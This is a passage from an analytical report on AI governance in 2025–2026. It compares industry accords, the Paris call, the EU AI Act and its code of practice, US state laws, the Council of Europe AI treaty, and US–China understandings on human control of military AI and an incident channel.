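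The accord includes Meta and xAI, which are outside the plan for a standards authority. But the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. That may have made the agreement easy to sign, which is the pattern Downs and his co-authors described.

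The audits are the most promising part of the accord, but each company can choose its own auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text names no single way of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits that covered quite different things, and comparing the results would tell a reader little. The signatories are to develop standards together at regular meetings. A company can also leave the accord without a legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcement.

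At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House was more cautious about the board committees, which it said the companies "will aim to" convene by the same day (quoted in CNA, 2026).

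These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can't tell whether a company has "robust" controls but can ask on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. The accord also says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the steps may serve as a draft for future legislation.

### The Paris call

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, and the Dutch government published it the next day. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The US and Chinese governments,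 Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration is meant to make separate practices comparable. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility across the industry and an early warning system for serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes a planned public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare different companies' models. The repository would leave out sensitive information, which probably includes much of what rivals or regulators would most want to know.

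Accounts differ on what the companies promised about stopping their systems. BetaKit reports that they committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) relays the French presidency's version, in which developers are to provide mechanisms for interrupting their models. The second version requires less, because a company can install an off switch and then decide not to use it. Neither matches the promise made at Seoul, which applied before release.

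The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. A signatory can leave by saying so, and a new one can join at any time. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the discussions but did not appear on the Canadian government's list of signatories. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even sympathetic governments may want to keep control over how they interpret shared rules.

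### Who has promised what to whom

| | Signatories | Duties | Checking | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Give outsiders access like that of employees | Evaluators inside the company | Either company can end the access |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Follow shared standards for tests, incident reports and audits | Certified auditors, perhaps its own tests | Undecided |
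| White House accord | Six companies and the US president | Internal controls, audits and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | No legal penalty |
| Paris call | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Share risk information, allow some outside testing, be able to interrupt models | A planned public repository, but no inspectors | No legal penalty |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four rows. Google joined the accord but not the Paris call, and Microsoft did the reverse. No Chinese developer appears in any of them, although Zhipu AI had accepted the Seoul commitments. Adding up the signatories would overstate coverage, since several companies have accepted only the duties they found convenient. The overlap also creates a practical difficulty, because Anthropic could satisfy an evaluator inside the company, an auditor under the accord and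 a future standards authority, each of which might apply a different test.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos of SaferAI, which later signed the Paris call, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only about 52%. The study did not measure whether the companies followed their frameworks.

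*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) came closer to measuring compliance. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. The paper scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

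A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have excellent security but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, while one with good publicity could score well on measures that work badly. The findings support the study's recommendation that companies should disclose how they meet a commitment in a form others can verify, but they can't show how many companies broke one.

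Journalists had earlier tried a simpler method. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked the same sixteen companies after the 2024 presidential election whether they would keep their promises under the new administration. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment isn't a breach, but a promise to a government may lose much of its force when that government leaves office. FedScoop also cites a summer 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on security testing, watermarks and insider threats, but less on public reporting of what models can do.

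A dispute over the Seoul commitments shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. The company, which had called the first release experimental, said it was meeting them. The Seoul text sets no deadline for such a report and appoints no one to decide whether an experimental release counts.

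### Three years of evidence

One developer's safety rule can spread quickly, at least in form. After the first developer published a safety framework in 2023, two rivals wrote comparable ones within eight months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require them within three years. The duty to publish a framework spread most easily. Publishing one takes little effort and doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, so the parties may have been in something close to a stag hunt, a situation in which each does best by cooperating if the others do too. The duty to stop when a model reaches a risk threshold also spread, but only while each company set its own threshold, and all three leading developers later qualified it.

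The record is much weaker evidence of what caused the spread, because governments, researchers and customers were all asking for safety policies at the same time. FedScoop similarly notes that companies might have tested their models even without the commitments they made to the Biden White House. A fair test would compare the signatories with similar companies that made no promise, but few frontier developers fit that description.

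Three years is also a short time in which to test rules about dangers that had mostly not yet arisen. Anthropic could afford its level 3 safeguards, so its compliance until then is weak evidence of what it would have done if the next level had required it to give up a profitable model for a year. Its revision of February 2026 suggests that it did not want to face that choice alone. The joint texts of late 2026 also don't show that the companies would accept a stricter agreement if the United States and China both backed it, because no one has offered them one.

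By February 2027 it should be clear which of the six companies met the accord's first deadlines for hiring an auditor and convening a board committee. But under the accord, auditors report to the company's own directors, so a company could meet every deadline with an audit that no outsider reads.

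## National and European AI laws as models for others

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York turned much of what AI developers had promised into legal duties. Developers can't rewrite these laws, whereas they can change their own safety policies overnight. The laws are still unilateral rules, but they can spread if companies apply them outside the territory where they are law or if other legislatures copy them.

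### How EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets, without treaties or threats. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions for this effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a willingness to make them strict. It also has to regulate something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it easier or cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to maintain a separate version for each market.

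Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide, and the de jure effect when other states write those rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because exporters that already comply with a rule have a reason to lobby for it at home, where some of their competitors don't comply. But Bradford observes that states often don't formally copy the rules.

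The last condition matters a lot for AI. Suppose the EU requires a developer to pay €5 million for an outside test of a model before selling it there. The developer can sell the tested model elsewhere at no extra cost, so customers everywhere get it. Now suppose the EU also requires the developer to switch off a feature that earns €40 million a year in other markets. If a separate European version costs €10 million a year, the developer will switch the feature off only in Europe. Rules about building and testing a model should therefore spread more easily than limits on what it does for customers.

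A company can also keep its products out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, American companies responded to other recent EU rules by suing or by releasing Europe-only versions of their products.

Drezner expected rival standards when great powers want different rules, while Bradford argued that the stricter regulator's rules prevail if her conditions hold. AI is a good test of this disagreement because the United States, the European Union and China want different rules for it.

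### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. They thought both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected companies to extend the rules abroad mainly for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software that manages workers. The draft put 5–15% of the EU's AI market in the high-risk category, and the European Commission estimated that compliance would add 6–10% to investment in developing these systems.

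The draft had no special duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might still affect these models if developers had to make changes early in development, since maintaining two versions from that point would be expensive. They also expected California to be more receptive than the US federal government, and thought China might copy parts of the law that did not restrict the state itself.

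They warned that copying a law may achieve little. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive had led to few significant lawsuits even in the EU.

The best-known evidence since then comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies. Only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cite the EU AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

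Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the act, but a foreign headquarters doesn't by itself exempt a company. The act also applies to foreign sellers and to some companies whose systems only produce output for use in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from imitation by other legislatures. The foundation's figures don't show how many of the 96 companies did more than the law required. Citing a law is also easier than changing a product, and only 12.4% of all the companies require a human to review individual AI decisions.

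*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

### Duties for the most capable models

The final AI Act became law in August 2024 and includes duties for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to ASIS International, the Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

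These duties are broad, so the Commission asked independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers could follow to meet them. The code's safety chapter has the same basic design as the developers' own frameworks. Each signatory divides risks into tiers, lists the safeguards each tier requires and states how much risk it will accept.

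The code requires several things that most developers had not promised. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must explain every revision in a changelog. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must review whether it followed the framework and record any breaches. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless an exception applies, for instance when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

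The code also keeps the duty to stop. If a model's risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Companies also set their own criteria under the Seoul commitments, but the code requires them to justify those criteria to a regulator.

Developers have therefore lost some control over interpretation. Following the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but according to the text, this is not "conclusive evidence" that it has met the law's requirements. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce in which the signatories discuss how to apply the code.

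The signatories include most of the leading Western developers. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had accepted all three chapters, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The first list had about 26 names, according to Kroet (2025), but all the large companies she mentioned were still listed. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the transparency and copyright chapters. TechInformed reports that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach" and that no Chinese company signed. Meta refused the whole code, saying it restricted innovation.

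Signing the EU code of practice is not entirely voluntary. Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and find another way to prove that it does. The law therefore covers more companies than those that signed, including Meta and any Chinese developer that sells a sufficiently powerful model in the EU.

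The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The often-quoted maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI.)

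It is less certain whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called it "a starting point for global standards", but they also wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 developers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not change the threshold, the same staff will have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier.

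### The delay of the high-risk rules

In November 2025, under pressure from businesses and lobby groups, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, duties due to start on 2 August 2026 would move to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery would move by a year to 2 August 2028.

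Legislators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The National Law Review reported that the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The deal did not grant every extension in full. The Commission wanted to give existing generative AI systems until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but the deal set the date at 2 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026).

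A law is still harder to change than a company policy. To postpone these rules, the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, in a public process that took about eight months. Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026 on its own authority. But the EU did postpone the rules before they had applied, so their passage in 2024 was a poor guide to when they would take effect. The delay gave more time to companies that had waited, after others had already paid to prepare.

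The EU kept the original dates for the duties that cover the most capable models. These duties apply to few companies, most of which already had safety frameworks, so there was probably less pressure to postpone them. For the same reason, the EU's decision to keep the dates is weaker evidence that it would hold to a more expensive rule.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois has followed with SB 315. The California and New York laws overlap with the European code but differ on how they check developers.

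| | EU act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Regulator gets an unredacted copy | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
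| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European threshold is one-tenth as high, and the two states reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fines differ even more, with a European maximum of $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

California does go further in one respect, by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and send summaries to a state office. A market-access rule can miss those risks.

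New York's law shows how an earlier law can weaken a later one. The legislature passed a bill that prohibited releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed this ban, the most demanding part of the bill, and brought the text much closer to California's, although New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. As a result, developers now face similar duties in both states.

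The similarities between the American and European texts are weak evidence that either side copied the other, because both drew on policies that developers had already written. The texts are at least compatible enough for one company to follow both. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, combines the European code, SB 53 and common elements of company policies in a single document. If many developers worldwide adopt such a document, they will have produced something close to a shared standard without any government negotiating it.

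The American laws also face opposition from the White House. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and linked some federal funding to states' compliance with federal AI policy. The governors of California, Colorado and New York said they would keep enforcing their laws. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, so Congress may be less hostile to state laws than the White House is, though it could still replace them with a weaker national law.

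### Copies in Asia and Latin America

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European law in several ways, including extra duties on "high-impact" systems and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. However, its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is little threat to a foreign developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before fining anyone.

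Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile as an example of legislators emulating the EU. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, but the bill still needed lower-house approval.

Japan's 2025 law instead promotes AI research and use, relies on cooperation from companies and contains no penalties. China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU finished its AI Act and has continued to write separate rules for particular technologies. According to IBTimes UK, China enacted more sector-specific AI regulations between 2021 and 2025 than any other jurisdiction.

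Siegmann and Anderljung warned that it is hard to tell whether a government is copying the EU or responding to the same problem. A distinctively European definition or threshold in a foreign law would be better evidence of copying, but South Korea's computing threshold matches California's. The EU has probably influenced the way many legislators classify AI risks, but it has been less successful in persuading them to adopt its penalties or supervision.

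China and the US federal government together have authority over nearly all frontier developers, and neither has copied the European law. IBTimes UK describes the American, Chinese and European systems as so structurally incompatible that a multinational can't run a single compliance programme. This favours Drezner's prediction for AI law as a whole, but METR's combined document suggests that Bradford could still be partly right about the much narrower task of testing frontier models.

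### From a legal duty to a technical standard

A law may require a system to be accurate and secure without specifying which tests to run. In the EU, technical standards provide that detail. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. A committee of experts from national standards bodies drafts it, and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume the company complies unless they can show otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but most companies would rather follow it than devise their own proof of compliance.

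The European bodies can also adopt a text from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, whose joint AI committee includes American and Chinese members. An EU duty can become part of an international standard, or an international standard can supply the details of EU law. Either way, the EU shares control of the wording. An ISO draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A large group of countries can therefore block a text, but a single reluctant country can't, unlike in Underdal's law of the least ambitious program.

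Standard-setting is slow. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline for the standards for high-risk systems, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. An international standard usually takes about three years, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The AI Act lets developers of frontier models rely on the code of practice until a European standard is available.

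A standard for frontier models could specify how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous capability, what records they must keep and who qualifies as an independent evaluator. It could also define a common format for incident reports. These details would make results from different companies comparable, which may not be true of audit results under the White House accord.

Standards bodies are less suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable or when a company must stop. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess its AI risks and review its own performance. Two developers with very different attitudes to catastrophic risk could both be certified. The engineers and company representatives on a standards committee have no mandate to settle these questions for the public. If a law doesn't settle them, the standard will probably let each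 developer decide.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. When the European Commission signed it for the EU that September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. The treaty shares the act's risk-based approach but requires much less.

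| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Detailed duties for companies and public bodies | General principles that each party puts into its own law |
| Private companies | Covered directly | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
| Exemptions | Military, defence and national security uses, and most research before release | National defence, national security, and research before release unless tests could affect human rights |
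| Enforcement | Fines and recalls | Reports to a conference of the parties |

The United States had pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies, and as a concession, each party may either apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU stated that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. In the terms used by Downs and his co-authors, the treaty has little depth for the EU, because the EU had already passed a law to do what it promised.

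The convention also contains no computing thresholds, model tests or required safeguards against theft, so a government could comply fully without having any rule written for frontier developers.

The treaty's weaker wording attracted a wider group of countries. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay, but not China. The United States signed under President Biden, and his successor's hostility to AI regulation makes ratification unlikely for now.

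Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the ratification followed on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of its member states has signed separately, so the three required from Council members will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

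## What states have agreed on human control and AI incidents

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exempt military uses of AI. Governments have negotiated those uses separately, focusing mostly on the idea that a human should stay in control of decisions to use force. The United States wrote versions of this rule for its own forces and then asked other states to accept it.

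### Human control over nuclear weapons

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers warnings of an attack as well as the launch. Human review of warnings mattered in September 1983, when Soviet satellites wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the Soviet leaders, a human would still have made the final decision, but on false information.

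Britain and France made the same promise in a paper the three governments wrote jointly for that summer's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed themselves to human control in nearly identical terms. They described the commitment as consistent with long-standing policy, and it required no change from any of them.

China joined in November 2024. After President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, both governments published accounts in which the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries had said so together, and the matching accounts leave little doubt about what they agreed. But the wording covers only the decision, which makes it less strict than the earlier rule. A state that let software judge whether it was under attack, and then asked its president whether to retaliate,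 could claim to be complying.

India has since taken a similar position. In October 2026, its delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times. Outsiders can't verify such a promise, just as they can't verify a no-first-use pledge, because the evidence is inside the state's command system.

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted on a stricter text demanding that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the result as 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the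 United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, all but China, India and Pakistan.

The three Western powers had promised something similar in 2022, so they probably objected to the resolution's terms rather than its principle. Their promise covered critical actions, and each government could decide which actions were critical. The resolution covered whole systems, including sensors and radio links that already run largely on their own. It also applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear powers dislike having that goal attached to practical demands. Voting yes would also have given states without nuclear weapons some say over how a nuclear power runs its arsenal.

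### Human judgment over other weapons

The American rule for other weapons is older and looser. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against a sudden mass attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

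The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is a flexible word and that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. The Pentagon therefore decides what its own rule means, and can rewrite it without asking Congress or an ally.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other states to endorse it. The first version contained the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons almost word for word. The United States then revised the text in talks with other governments and relaunched it that November without the nuclear sentence, which had been its most specific commitment. The United States may have seen the sentence as an unnecessary source of disagreement, since most of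 the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons and it would not have applied to them.

The declaration's remaining provisions are a list of good practices. Endorsing states should review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia, China and India had not. The United States already did most of these things under its own directive. A smaller military with no AI policy may have had more to change, but the declaration has no procedure for checking whether it made those changes.

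American support for joint texts in this field has also proved easy to reverse. In 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists only North Korea and Russia as opponents, and the United States did not abstain. The full Assembly passed the next year's resolution by 167 votes to 5, again with few abstentions, but the United States voted against it. The main decision in that text was to hold informal talks in Geneva. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the two votes.

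### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so many states have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the text undermined the expert group already working under the convention. In December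 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 to call for informal consultations in New York, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for a text urging the convention's parties to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In autumn 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

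Support has stayed at about 160 states for four years. The resolutions have become slightly more ambitious in what they request, but none of them limits a weapon, so a state could vote yes every year and keep buying autonomous drones. The vote totals are better evidence that most governments want negotiations than that they would accept a particular rule.

The convention's parties made some progress in Geneva in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A shared definition helps because states can't limit a weapon until they agree what it is. A drone with a remote pilot, for example, isn't autonomous just because nobody is on board. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused the United States,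 Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations on actual rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for this. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could also view it pessimistically.

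Dias (2026), in *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028*, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. That law already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon it uses. About 100 countries say specific rules are needed because general principles don't settle how much a commander must know about what a machine will attack. Russia also raised procedural objections that led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, a tactic that works well in a body where one state can block a decision.

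The outcome is close to what Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts. The supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments dissatisfied with its landmine rules did in the 1990s to get a complete ban. Most of the world's states joined the resulting Ottawa treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons among the 100 willing countries would probably face the same trade-off between strictness and membership, with the main developers of these weapons outside it.

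### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese wording from the state news agency Xinhua.

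| Account | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision that involves AI |
| Bessent, same interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation |
| Xinhua, on what Xi told Trump | The two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" | All AI, but no particular decision |
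| Both governments, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use |

Bessent's two sentences describe different rules. Under the first, a human would take part whenever software chose a target. Under the second, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. The second rule is compatible with the American position in Geneva, and it's hard to see how the first could be.

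The Chinese sentence doesn't mention the armed forces, and it reports what Xi proposed to Trump rather than what the two agreed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the official Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. No joint text or American readout seems to have appeared since. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

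The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, but it is much less secure. In 2024 both governments put the same sentence in writing, whereas in 2026 one American official described the agreement on television and China has not published a matching sentence. If a Chinese commander let software start an attack, the United States would have no Chinese text of the Shenzhen understanding to cite.

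Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right that it can survive the rivalry. The leaders still met three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November. A more sceptical explanation is that the agreement survives because it requires so little. No government is known to let software start a major military operation, so both countries can keep the promise without changing their plans.

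The promise could become harder to keep if one side's weapons came to react faster than people can, because its rival would be tempted to remove humans from its own decisions too. A public commitment might make that step somewhat more awkward. It would help more if the two governments had defined human involvement, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control.

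### The US–China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have put more in writing about AI accidents. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official AI talks, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September round, which the US Treasury was to lead, as the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

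When Xi visited Washington later that month, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which some people compare to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each side has publicly accepted the dialogue and the channel in its own words. The White House's version (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) closely matches the Chinese foreign ministry's (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), except that the White House writes "SI" where the ministry writes "AI".

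They have not publicly settled what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI.

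Sisson's distinction affects how useful the channel could be. A government whose company has caused an accident wants the other side to know that it was an accident, but a government that ordered an attack might well use the channel to make the same claim. The side that receives the call would need some way to tell the two apart, such as logs from the company's computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it's unclear how either government would show that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate.

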